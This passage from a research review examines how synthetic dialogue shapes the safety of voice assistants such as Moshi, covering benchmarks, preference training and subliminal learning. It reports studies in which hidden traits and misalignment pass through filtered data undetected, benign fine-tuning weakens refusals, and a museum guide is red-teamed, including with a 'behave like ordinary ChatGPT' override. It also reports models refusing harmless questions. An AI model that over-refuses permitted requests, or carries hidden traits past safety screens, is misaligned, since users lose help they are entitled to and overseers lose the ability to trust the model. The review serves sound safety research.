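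The naturalness scores also call for caution. GPT-4o gave English scripts by the largest of three Llama models an average of 91.6, compared with 85.9 for DailyTalk, a set of dialogues recorded by voice actors. Wang and colleagues then asked three people to rate 100 samples from each source. The correlation between their naturalness scores and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for DailyTalk (1 would be perfect), but only 0.40 for the largest model's scripts. Part of the drop may be a statistical effect, because GPT-4o gave nearly all of those scripts similar scores, which left little variation to correlate. Even so, when GPT-4o scores one good script slightly above another, that is weak evidence that people would prefer it too.

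Judges can do better on narrower questions. *Controllable Dialogue Simulation with In-Context Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write conversations about booking hotels and restaurants, along with a record of the user's requests. A second model, trained on as few as 85 human dialogues, checked for requests missing from the record. A simple rule deleted entries the user had never mentioned, such as "cheap" when the user had not talked about price. The method corrected the labels without changing the user's words, but a developer can also divide checks for harmful content between a model and a rule.

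### Controlling what the assistant says

The developer starts with written rules, which go into the prompt for the model that writes the scripts. For each kind of harmful answer, the rules should state what the assistant does instead. A critic can check a rule like "If the user insults a group of people, disagree in one sentence and don't lecture," whereas "Be safe" leaves the decision to the writing model. Spoken dialogue also needs rules that a text chatbot would not. One of Moshi's prompts, for role-playing scenes, called for "a lot of backchanneling," and without a further rule the writing model could put an approving "mm-hm" after a racist remark.

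A second model, the critic, then reads the rules, the user's words and the assistant's reply, and gives a verdict with a reason. The developer can discard a script that fails or send it back to be rewritten, with the reason attached. It is better to use a different model from the one that wrote the script, since a model may fail to flag faults in its own writing. The critic will still make mistakes, and the developer can estimate how many by labelling a sample by hand, as in an audit of a public corpus.

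Rules and critics keep bad answers out, but the assistant also needs examples of good answers to bad requests. Défossez and colleagues generated conversations in which the user asks unethical or sexually explicit questions and Moshi refuses. Conversations with several such requests are probably more useful than single questions, because the filters in the talking toys that PIRG tested became less reliable as conversations went on. The refusals should also sound right, so the scripts should avoid sentences like Gabbo's reminder about guidelines in reply to a child who said "I love you."

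A voice assistant also needs training examples in which it disagrees with the user. Défossez and colleagues noticed that the right answer to the user's question was positive in the vast majority of their scripts. They therefore added questions with a false premise, such as "Is the Eiffel Tower in Beijing?", to which Moshi answers no and corrects the user. An assistant that has learned to say yes to nearly everything is likely to agree with bigoted statements too. Training on factual corrections may help a little, but it seems safer to include scripts in which the user says something hateful and the assistant politely disagrees.

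Refusal examples can teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Suppose 100 requests in the scripts mention a knife and the assistant refuses 95 of them. A model that used only the word "knife" would score best by refusing 95% of such requests, even those about how to chop an onion. If the developer adds 300 harmless requests about knives, each with a helpful answer, that model would score best by refusing 24%. A model could now score much better by also using the rest of the request.

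The most useful harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. "How do I get the paint off my car door?" should get an answer, while the same question about the neighbour's car should not. One way to find such harmless requests is to search for those a model refuses, as Reflection AI did with its own model.

In speech, a harmless request may also sound like a harmful one. When asked about the word "sexual", the plush rabbit refused to help with killing, apparently because it had misheard. One remedy, suggested by Moshi's scripts with misspelled questions, is for an assistant that is unsure what it heard to ask the user to repeat the question. This does little harm if the request was innocent, and it avoids providing harmful information otherwise.

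### Synthesising both voices

Défossez and colleagues trained their own synthesiser, which produces both speakers' tracks. They fine-tuned it on 170 hours of conversations recorded with a separate channel for each speaker. They did not train Moshi on these recordings, but it could learn some of their timing from the synthetic speech.

Défossez and colleagues hired one actor for Moshi's voice, who recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles. They varied the user's voice at random from script to script so that Moshi would learn to understand different accents. Always giving the assistant the same voice also has a safety benefit, because a speech-to-speech model might otherwise start to imitate the person it is talking to. They found that this was enough by itself to almost entirely stop Moshi from speaking in another voice.

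Wang and colleagues' toolkit matches voices to characters. It searches Common Voice, a public collection of recordings labelled with the speakers' age, gender and other details, for someone who fits the description in the plan. The synthesiser then copies that person's voice. Wu and colleagues used three synthesisers and more than 100,000 short voice samples so that their model would not learn the quirks of one artificial voice.

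### Adding interruptions and noise

SpeechDialogueFactory puts a pause of scripted length between turns. This makes the rhythm less mechanical, but nobody talks over anyone else. Wu and colleagues also synthesised their conversations turn by turn, so they added interruptions afterwards. Whenever an answer lasted more than four seconds, the user had a 10% chance of cutting in at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through. The assistant's track continued for another 0.64 seconds, to imitate a reaction time, and then fell silent. This teaches the model to stop when someone interrupts, whatever it was saying.

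Synthetic speech is also unrealistically clean. Défossez and colleagues made the user's track louder or quieter in half of the examples and added background noise in 30%, ranging from barely audible to louder than the speech. They also added reverberation and a faint copy of Moshi's own voice, delayed by between a tenth and half a second, in 30% of the examples. A device's microphone picks up a similar echo from its loudspeaker, and a full-duplex model trained without such echoes might mistake them for a user interrupting.

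Wu and colleagues added noise from a collection of 10,000 background clips to half of their examples. They also used 20,000 hours of material with real speech. For this, a language model read transcripts of existing recordings and wrote a question about each one. The recordings were short and contained little information, but the voices and background noise were real.

### Checking the audio

A good script can still produce a bad recording, so Wang and colleagues check each recording in three ways. A program predicts how listeners would rate the sound quality. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and the toolkit counts the words that differ from the script. Another program compares consecutive turns by the same character and flags any change of voice.

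The recogniser got 2.4% of the words wrong with the better-sounding of the two synthesisers, compared with 7.1% for DailyTalk's human actors. This suggests that synthetic speech is clear, but also that it is easier to understand than real speech, so a model trained only on clean synthetic recordings might do worse with real users.

An average error rate can hide a dangerous mistake. If the synthesiser drops "not" from "Do not take these with alcohol," the error rate for a 300-word conversation is only 0.3%. For scripts that give medical or safety advice, a developer should run the critic again on the transcript of the finished audio. Tone needs a separate check, because a synthesiser can read a kind sentence sarcastically. Automatic tools are still poor at detecting this, so people should listen to a sample of the audio, particularly the refusals.

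### Where synthetic dialogue enters Moshi's training

Moshi learned from synthetic dialogue only at the end of its training.

| Stage | Material | Who plays the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Text pretraining | 2.1 trillion tokens of text | Nobody |
| Audio pretraining | 7 million hours of mostly English audio, with text mixed in | Nobody, because all speakers share one track |
| First two-track stage | The same audio, with one speaker separated by software | A speaker picked at random |
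| Second two-track stage | Fisher's 2,000 hours of phone calls | A caller picked at random |
| Instruction stage | Over 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue | Moshi, in the actor's voice |

Moshi could not learn to handle interruptions in the first two-track stage, because the software silenced one person's track whenever that person was not talking, and the tracks never overlapped. Fisher's real calls provided the overlapping speech. In the instruction stage, Moshi trained on the equivalent of 81,000 hours of synthetic speech, or about four passes through the collection.

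Moshi first learned from millions of hours of public conversation, and synthetic dialogue then taught it to behave like an assistant. Xu and colleagues' experiments with text chatbots give some reason to worry about this order, since polite conversation late in training did not help much when users provoked the model. But those polite conversations contained few examples of how to answer provocation, whereas Moshi's scripts included refusals.

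### What the writing model passes on

A model trained on scripts copies the assistant's way of talking as well as its knowledge. Wu and colleagues' model mostly answered open-ended questions in one sentence after the first stage of training, in which most turns were one sentence long. It gave longer answers after training on the question-and-answer scripts.

The voice assistant can pick up unwanted habits from the writing model in the same way as length, though they are harder to notice. If the writing model flatters users, apologises too much or refuses to discuss medicine, its scripts will show the same habits, and the voice assistant will learn them through ordinary next-token prediction. A critic can catch these habits if the rules mention them. Using several writing models, as Wu and colleagues did, reduces the influence of any one model's habits, but not of habits that all the models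 share.

Removing the visible faults from synthetic data may not be enough to make it safe for training. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic training data for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The researchers instructed a model to include harmful actions in the data, then filtered those actions out. Models fine-tuned on the filtered data still became misaligned, meaning they acted against their developers' intentions. When the instructions did not ask for harmful actions, the amount of misalignment depended on which model had generated the data. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the choice of words or the order of the actions.

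### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a language model can pass on a preference to another model through training data that never mentions it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in a strict format, and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on these lists. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it chose owls much more often than before.

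The effect also occurred with other animals, with trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's reasoning about mathematics gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, even though Cloud and colleagues had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. They could not reliably detect the traits in the data, either by reading it themselves or by using language models as classifiers. A critic that checks the meaning of a script could therefore miss such a trait.

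In these experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same trained network, called the base model. Number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point.

A little mathematics shows why a shared start matters. Let the student have parameters θ, and let the teacher have θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that made it love owls. Give both models the same input, on any subject. For a small Δ, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. If training takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, the student's parameters change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this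 step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta \, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers. This argument would not apply if the two models had started from different parameters, because their outputs would then differ for many reasons unrelated to owls. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a single small step. The theorem does not predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps on ordinary text.

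Later experiments mostly agree that a shared base model matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested letter counting. A student picked up part of the skill from its teacher's answers to general instructions, gaining 16.8 percentage points over the base model, but a student from another model family gained nothing. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) reported transfer between models that did not share their starting parameters, training text, size or design. These models had been trained only to predict text, not yet to chat. A shared base model seems to make transfer much more likely, but using a different one does not guarantee that nothing will transfer.

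Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* contradicts this finding and reports the effect without LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the opening instruction. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in 13% when given none, compared with 9% before training. This gives developers a practical reason to test an assistant with the exact instructions it will have in use.

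The experiment most relevant to dialogue scripts used ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal to paraphrase texts, then strictly filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training a student model on the rest raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the texts contradicted it. Converting scripts to speech would not remove such a signal if it lies in the choice of words, because the words stay the same.

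A preference for an animal is very different from a tendency to insult people or give dangerous advice. When *Nature* published the study by Cloud and colleagues in 2026, they acknowledged that the traits they tested were simple and that it was unclear how more complex ones would pass on, according to Nature Asia. The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Across their main experiments, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases. A developer who worries that the model writing the dialogue is dismissive of women should therefore test the assistant for related prejudices too.

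Moshi comes close to meeting the original condition, because Helium generated its scripts and was also the starting point for its main network. But long training on audio had changed Moshi's parameters before it was trained on the scripts, which may have weakened any effect. Défossez and colleagues published their work before anyone had described subliminal learning, so they had no reason to test for it. Wu and colleagues' model is further from the condition, because it started from a small Qwen2.5 model, while its scripts came from a larger Qwen2.5 model and two models from other families.

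A developer can look for traits inherited from the model that writes the scripts by training two copies of the assistant, one on that model's scripts and one on scripts from an unrelated model, and comparing their answers. Training two copies is expensive, but a small version of the assistant may be enough for a first test.

Better screening should help with some of the problem. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), language models predicted what misbehaviour a set of training data would cause, and a classifier used the predictions to decide what to remove. This method found harmful examples in UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. For three of the four models tested, it left less misalignment than the same classifier without the predictions, and for the fourth the two methods tied. But *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment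 Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Developers can also examine the trained model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026) extends the research beyond text-only models and identifies inherited traits from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's parameters. The method does not need access to the training data, so it could help a company that buys its scripts from someone else.

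## How far synthetic dialogue has reduced harmful answers

Few researchers have measured whether synthetic dialogue makes voice assistants safer, though there are good reasons to expect that it does. For voice models, the evidence comes mainly from one safety score for Moshi and one experiment that trained Moshi further on corrected conversations. Experiments with text chatbots add some detail. The work on Moshi relies on two tests, ALERT and XSTest, which reward different behaviour.

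### What ALERT and XSTest measure

*ALERT* (Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a model responds safely to risky requests. The researchers started from a collection of people's attempts to provoke a chatbot, kept each person's first message and dropped the harmless ones. To fill gaps, they added requests built from templates, such as "tell me how to" followed by an illegal activity, and had a language model reword them. The set contains about 15,000 requests in 32 categories, from kidnapping to cannabis. A second set of about 30,000 requests adds tricks, such as asking the model to play a character with no rules.

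Another model, Llama Guard, labels each answer as safe or unsafe. If *P* is the full set of requests, $P_c$ the requests in category *c*, and $S_c$ the share of those that received a safe answer, the overall score is

$$S = \sum_c \frac{|P_c|}{|P|}\, S_c.$$

Each category counts in proportion to its number of requests, so *S* is simply the share of all answers that are safe.

ALERT contains no harmless requests, so an assistant that always replied "I can't help with that" would score 100%. A reply about the weather would also count as safe if the assistant had misheard a request for a bomb recipe. Tedeschi and colleagues found that the GPT models they tested often gave stock refusals, and they recommend using ALERT alongside a test of helpfulness.

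*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) also covers over-refusal. It contains 250 harmless questions that sound harmful, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" and "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" It also has 200 harmful counterparts with as few changes as possible, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. In the paper's tests, a version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. An early Mistral model refused almost none of them, but it also answered even the most harmful questions.

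Later researchers often reduce XSTest to a single accuracy figure. If an assistant answers a share *a* of the harmless questions and refuses a share *r* of the harmful ones, and all 450 questions count equally, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{250a + 200r}{450}.$$

An assistant that answered everything would score 55.6%, and one that refused everything would score 44.4%. Very different assistants can also get the same score. One that answers 90% of the harmless questions and refuses 27% of the harmful ones scores about 62%, as does one that answers 70% and refuses 52%.

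### Moshi's score in 2024

Défossez and colleagues reported an ALERT score of 83.05% for Moshi, so about one answer in six was unsafe. Moshi ranked eighth of eleven in a comparison with ten text models, including GPT-4 (99.18%), OLMo (85.90%), Mistral (75.45%) and Alpaca (62.13%). Défossez and colleagues describe Moshi's safety as satisfying, but Tedeschi and colleagues class any model below 90% as "highly unsafe."

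Moshi's last training stage included synthetic conversations in which it refused unethical and sexual requests. The score does not show how much the refusals helped, because there is no matching score for a Moshi trained on the same scripts without them. If that model had scored 60%, the refusals would have prevented more than half of the unsafe answers, but if it had scored 83%, they would have made no difference on this test.

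Comparing Moshi with other models does not show how much synthetic dialogue reduced harmful answers. Moshi differs from Mistral in its pretraining text, its fine-tuning and its use of speech, and any of these could affect the score. Mistral is also a low standard for safety. After Röttger and colleagues showed the company unsafe answers from one of its early chat models, it added a release note describing that model as intentionally unmoderated. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that the GPT models are products with additional safeguards, so their scores do not reflect training alone.

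Défossez and colleagues graded only Moshi's words. An answer with polite words and a contemptuous tone would have counted as safe.

### Correcting real conversations

The most informative experiment on a voice model is in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Anne Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, several of whom had worked on Moshi, let many people talk to the model about whatever they liked, then used the conversations to find and correct its mistakes.

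A speech recogniser transcribed the users' side with the timing of each word, and the researchers deleted the users' recordings to protect privacy. A text model, Mistral Large 2, then used the transcripts to rate Moshi's replies on helpfulness, safety, accuracy, instruction-following, tone, interruptions of the user and failures to respond. Because language models are unreliable judges of timing, a separate program also checked for interruptions and long silences.

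For each low-rated reply, the researchers built a preference pair that marked Moshi's original reply as worse and a corrected one as better. If the content was at fault, Mistral Large 2 wrote the correction. If Moshi had interrupted, the corrected reply began only after the user had finished. If Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral Large 2 wrote a reply.

The researchers then used a speech synthesiser to regenerate the users' turns with their original timing and to produce the new replies in Moshi's voice. According to the paper's main text, they kept the original audio of Moshi's other turns, but a figure caption describes both sides as synthetic.

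The training data was only partly synthetic. The users' words and Moshi's mistakes were real, while the corrections and most of the voices were artificial. This is an advantage over a script written from scratch, because the corrections address mistakes that Moshi made with real users. However, the experiment does not test fully synthetic dialogue.

The researchers obtained 154,301 pairs from conversations that did not overlap. Timing was the only problem in 57% of the pairs, and in most of these Moshi had failed to answer. Another 20% had only a content problem, and 23% had both. Because silence was so common, the researchers reduced its share in their final selection of 93,490 pairs. Of these, 73% involved a content problem.

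### How the preference training works

Just before each slice of sound, Moshi predicts a text token. The token is part of a word it is about to say or, when it has nothing to say, a filler called padding. Wu and colleagues applied preference training only to these text tokens. They used a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of answers without needing a separate model to score them. Training minimises

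$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

*x* is the conversation so far, $y_w$ is the better ("winning") reply and $y_l$ is the worse ("losing") one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for the text tokens of reply *y*, given the conversation and the sound of both speakers, and θ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before this training began. $|y|$ is the length of the reply, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.3, controls how closely training holds the model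 to the frozen copy.

At the start, the model and the frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and *L* is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If training then makes every token of the better reply 10% more probable and every token of the worse reply 10% less probable, the two length-adjusted logarithms become 0.095 and −0.105. Their difference is 0.20, multiplying by β gives 0.06, and *L* falls to about 0.663. The result is the same for replies of 5 tokens and 50 because the formula divides by length.

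Including the sound tokens in the objective made training unstable. In one such version, the two safety scores averaged 69.9, compared with 77.8 for text alone, and Moshi also answered fewer factual questions correctly. The method therefore trains Moshi directly on which words to say and when, but not on tone, so it would be a poor way to stop an assistant from sounding sarcastic.

### What changed after the training

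Moshi's ALERT score rose from 80.0 to 85.3, so unsafe answers fell by about a quarter, from 20.0% to 14.7%. Its XSTest accuracy rose from 61.8 to 70.4, which is about 39 more correct responses out of 450. In one example, a user asked for the best way to break into a house. The original Moshi offered tips, while the newly trained version declined and asked whether the user had a different question.

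These ALERT scores are not comparable with the 83.05 from 2024, because Wu and colleagues graded transcripts of Moshi's speech and used a different classifier, WildGuard, to decide whether each reply was a refusal. Measuring the effect of training requires scores from the same experiment.

The improvement varied by topic, which the overall score does not show. Safe answers became 24% more common for requests about kidnapping and 17% more common for requests about suicide. For requests about illegal drugs, safe answers became 1% less common, and about four in ten answers were still unsafe.

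The same pairs also helped a version of Moshi with a different but fairly similar voice. Its ALERT score rose from 78.2 to 87.2 and its XSTest accuracy from 54.1 to 67.1, but its replies also grew from 19 words to 91. In early trials with a very different voice, training sometimes failed, perhaps because Moshi had to continue conversations in which its earlier turns were in another voice.

People also talked to the original and retrained versions of Moshi, and other people rated the transcripts for coherence, engagement and relevance. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the retrained version did better on all three. In longer ones the results were mixed, possibly because most of the pairs corrected only the first bad reply in a conversation. Nobody rated the transcripts for harm, so the evidence for the safety gains comes from automatic tests. At least one of these, XSTest, used synthetic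 voices for the questions, and an assistant trained on synthetic voices may do better on such a test than with real users.

### Which corrections helped

The researchers also trained Moshi on each type of pair separately. In the table, reply length is roughly the number of words Moshi says before it falls silent.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | ALERT | XSTest | Safety average | Reply length |
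|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Moshi) | 0 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content only | 30,045 | 79.9 | 55.4 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Moshi interrupted | 16,177 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Moshi stayed silent | 72,223 | 84.5 | 69.8 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| Both timing problems | 88,400 | 84.3 | 68.9 | 76.6 | 87.0 |
| All types | 154,301 | 84.2 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Final selection | 93,490 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

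Training on the content pairs alone lowered the safety average from 70.9 to 67.7, even though they are the ones that replace a bad answer with a better one. Training on the silence pairs raised the average from 70.9 to 77.2. There were more silence pairs, but quantity cannot fully explain the difference, because the interruption pairs were the smallest group and still raised the ALERT score by three points, while the content pairs left it unchanged.

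The drop for content pairs is less certain than it looks from the averages. Almost all of it comes from XSTest, where the model got about 29 fewer of the 450 questions right. With so few questions, chance could just barely produce a difference of that size, 6.4 points. The average gives XSTest the same weight as ALERT, which has far more requests.

The content pairs also did no visible harm as part of a mixture, since the model trained on all types had a slightly higher safety average than the one trained only on timing problems. The researchers did not publish separate results for pairs that corrected a safety problem, and many of the content pairs must have corrected factual errors or unhelpful replies instead. The second row therefore does not show that correcting unsafe answers is pointless.

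### Why fixing silence might raise a safety score

Nobody has tested why the silence pairs helped so much, so the explanations that follow are conjectures.

The safety scores may partly measure whether Moshi responds at all. On three tests of factual knowledge that Wu and colleagues also ran, its average score rose from 36.1% to 39.4% after training on the silence pairs, but only to 36.7% after training on the content pairs. The silence pairs probably raised the score by getting Moshi to answer questions it could already have got right but had sometimes failed to answer, rather than by teaching it many facts.

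Another experiment measured how often Moshi misses its turn. *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026) fine-tuned Moshi on synthetic conversations with carefully placed pauses and interruptions. Before this training, Moshi spoke at 44% of the points where the reference conversation gave it a turn, and afterwards it spoke at 85%. The test conversations were not safety tests, so these percentages do not show how often Moshi was silent on ALERT or XSTest.

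If Moshi says nothing when asked a harmless question, such as how to gut a fish, that should lower its XSTest score. If the ALERT classifier counts silence as safe, getting Moshi to speak more cannot by itself raise the ALERT score, and might lower it. The ALERT score rose by 4.5 points, so either the classifier counted some silences as failures to refuse, or Moshi's spoken answers had become safer.

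They may have become safer because the silence pairs contained many more full answers written by a careful model. Mistral Large 2 had to write a complete answer for each silence pair, but for a content pair the researchers asked it to change the original reply as little as possible if the reply could be saved. If this explanation is right, synthetic replies did make Moshi safer, but through pairs intended to fix its timing.

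Most of the gain does not seem to require longer replies, though they could also help by leaving more room for a warning or a refusal. Without the division by length, Moshi's replies averaged 24 words, hardly longer than before, yet its ALERT score still rose to 83.2 and its XSTest score to 67.6. With the division and a larger β of 2.0, replies averaged 34.5 words and the scores were 85.9 and 72.7, slightly higher than those of the model the researchers chose.

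With the content pairs, Moshi scored 55.4 on XSTest, almost exactly what an assistant would get by answering everything. The instructions for the corrected replies called for helpful, informal and cheerful answers, which may have made Moshi more likely to comply with any request. However, a model that had stopped refusing should also have lost points on ALERT, and this one did not. Separate results for the harmless and harmful halves of XSTest would help show whether Moshi had stopped refusing, as would counting silences separately from refusals.

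### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

A related risk is that training on entirely harmless speech can make a model less likely to refuse harmful questions. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three models that understand speech on harmless spoken questions and answers. They then asked the models harmful questions in a synthetic voice and had a classifier judge the answers.

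Fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples made harmful answers more common in 15 of 18 comparisons, which varied the model, the amount of data and the test. On one test, Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to 7.7% of requests before fine-tuning and to between 14% and 25% afterwards. The effect was erratic: Kimi-Audio's rate rose from 4.6% to 32.7% with three-quarters of the examples, but fell to 2.9% with half.

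The choice of examples mattered even more. When the researchers picked the quarter of examples closest in meaning to harmful requests, Kimi-Audio's rate rose to 87.1%. They could not tell these examples from the others by reading them. A developer could therefore check synthetic scripts for harmful content, correctly find none, and still end up with a less safe assistant.

The fine-tuned models still seemed to distinguish harmful requests internally, but no longer refused them. That may be why the damage was easy to limit. Adding a written safety instruction during use brought harmful answers close to zero. Choosing training examples very different from harmful requests also preserved most of the refusals.

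This could help explain the result for content pairs in Moshi, if most of those pairs concerned harmless subjects. The link is speculative, because Roh and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, not preference training, and did not test Moshi. Their finding applies more directly to synthetic dialogue, where scripts about recipes and train times can weaken refusals that the model learned earlier, as mathematics problems did for the text models in *Safety Pretraining*. Developers should test for harmful answers after every round of fine-tuning, including rounds unrelated to safety.

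### Text chatbots trained on synthetic arguments

Researchers have tested synthetic safety conversations more directly in text. For *UNIWIZ*, Das and Srihari (2024) had Claude 2.1 write conversations in which a user makes an objectionable remark and keeps defending it while the assistant keeps arguing against it. The remarks came from ProsocialDialog, an earlier collection of conversations about problematic behaviour, and the user's bad intentions came from a large database of everyday knowledge. Claude then continued each conversation with facts about something mentioned in it, so that the assistant also learned to give accurate information.

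After quality checks, 17,638 conversations remained, averaging about 17 turns each. Their length is useful because chatbots often give in when a user persists. Das and Srihari show an older chatbot that argued against a user's harmful plan for a few turns and then endorsed it.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on these conversations and, for comparison, another on ProsocialDialog and FaithDial, a collection designed to keep a chatbot's answers faithful to its sources. Both models then responded to 300 prompts that called for some kind of objection. Claude 2.1 chose the reply from the model trained on the new conversations 57% of the time and the other model's 43%.

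This is better evidence than Moshi's single score because both models started from the same network. But Claude wrote one of the training sets and also judged the replies, so it may have favoured replies in its own style. The training sets also differed in length and subject. The researchers trained a version without the arguments but reported only its knowledge and reasoning scores, so the arguments' contribution to safety is unknown.

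A second version, given further preference training, still did worse on safety than Mistral's own instruction-trained model. Das and Srihari suggest that Mistral had used far more data. Their model could also be unhelpful. When asked which US state produces the most peaches, it apologised and said it had no factual reply. The researchers reasonably present this as better than a confident mistake, but they did not measure how often the model declined questions it could have answered.

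### A museum guide that repeated its visitors

In an older study, synthetic training reduced one kind of harm but not another. Lewis and White (2023), in *Mitigating Harms of LLMs via Knowledge Distillation*, worked on a talking guide for a science museum in Columbus, Ohio. The existing guide matched each question to one of about 130 prepared answers. The researchers wanted a more flexible guide but did not trust ChatGPT to talk to families.

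The researchers instead used ChatGPT to produce training data. It rephrased 253 conversations from the old guide and simulated 403 new ones. All 656 conversations cost about $60. The researchers used them to train T5-large, a small text model, and tested only this part of the system, without speech.

Lewis compared the two by trying four ways of getting a toxic reply, 20 times each. ChatGPT had instructions to act as the museum guide.

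| Method | Toxic replies from ChatGPT | Toxic replies from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a toxic subject to the museum or linguistics | 16 | 1 |
| Telling it to behave like ordinary ChatGPT | 11 | 0 |
| Asking about exhibits that do not exist | 18 | 2 |
| Getting it to repeat the user's words | 0 | 18 |

Over all 80 attempts, ChatGPT gave 45 toxic replies and the trained model gave 21. The trained model rarely, if ever, introduced toxic content itself. Even its three toxic replies in the first and third rows repeated something from the conversation. When told that grenades were fun toys, it suggested asking a member of staff. When then asked whether they were fun toys, it agreed, but said it was not sure whether they were real.

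The synthetic dialogue seems to have left the guide with little toxic material of its own, but it does not seem to have taught the guide to disagree. The researchers put no hostile visitors in the training data, so the guide had no examples of how to answer one. This is another case of the yea-sayer effect, and another reason to write hostile users into the scripts.

Some of the improvement may have come from the small model's lack of harmful information. ChatGPT could describe how explosive devices are made, but a much smaller model trained on museum conversations may have lacked that information. A developer could not expect the same benefit from a capable assistant. The evidence is also limited because one of the researchers did all the testing and judging, and because the 2023 version of ChatGPT is obsolete.

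### The wording of synthetic refusals

Refusals in the training data can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as in the example of the requests about knives. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace this to what they call refusal triggers, which include both harmful and harmless wording. They reduce the problem in text models by accounting for these triggers during fine-tuning.

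The wording of refusals in training data also affects which requests a model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided the refusals in text training data into a stock sentence, such as "I can't help with that," and the reason that follows. The stock sentences encouraged models to rely on superficial cues, so they treated a question about shooting a good photo like one about shooting a person. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe.

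Developers can easily include specific reasons for refusals in synthetic dialogue, since they control every word of the assistant's replies. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house, the scripted assistant could skip the stock refusal and say that breaking in would frighten the neighbour and might lead to arrest. Nobody appears to have tried this with a speech-to-speech model, but a short reason would probably also sound more natural.

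### The comparison that is missing

A search of recent research papers found no experiment that trained the same voice model on real dialogue and on synthetic dialogue and compared the harmful answers. Such a study may exist, particularly inside a company. The experiment with corrected conversations compares Moshi before and after training, so it cannot show whether corrections written by people would have worked better or worse.

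The closest study to this question, *TurnTurk-GPT* (2026), trained text models to predict when a Turkish speaker has finished a turn. The model trained only on synthetic dialogue performed worst of the trained models, and training on synthetic dialogue before real dialogue brought no significant gain over real dialogue alone. This is probably because the synthetic turns were short, complete sentences without hesitations or corrections. The experiment did not measure harm, and dialogue that is poor for learning turn-taking could still be good for learning what to say.

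A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same number of hours of dialogue, one on recorded conversations and the other on synthetic conversations about the same subjects. A third copy could train on the recordings with harmful turns filtered out. Without the third copy, an advantage for synthetic dialogue might only mean that the scripts contained fewer insults, which a developer could also achieve by cleaning the recordings.

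## What is lost without real conversations, and how to mix the two

Without a test that directly compares real and scripted dialogue, a developer has to work out what each would leave the assistant unprepared for. The useful measure is coverage, which is how much of what real users say, and how they say it, resembles the training data. An assistant can behave perfectly in every situation its scripts contain and still give a dangerous answer when a user brings up something the scripts don't cover.

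### What scripts leave out

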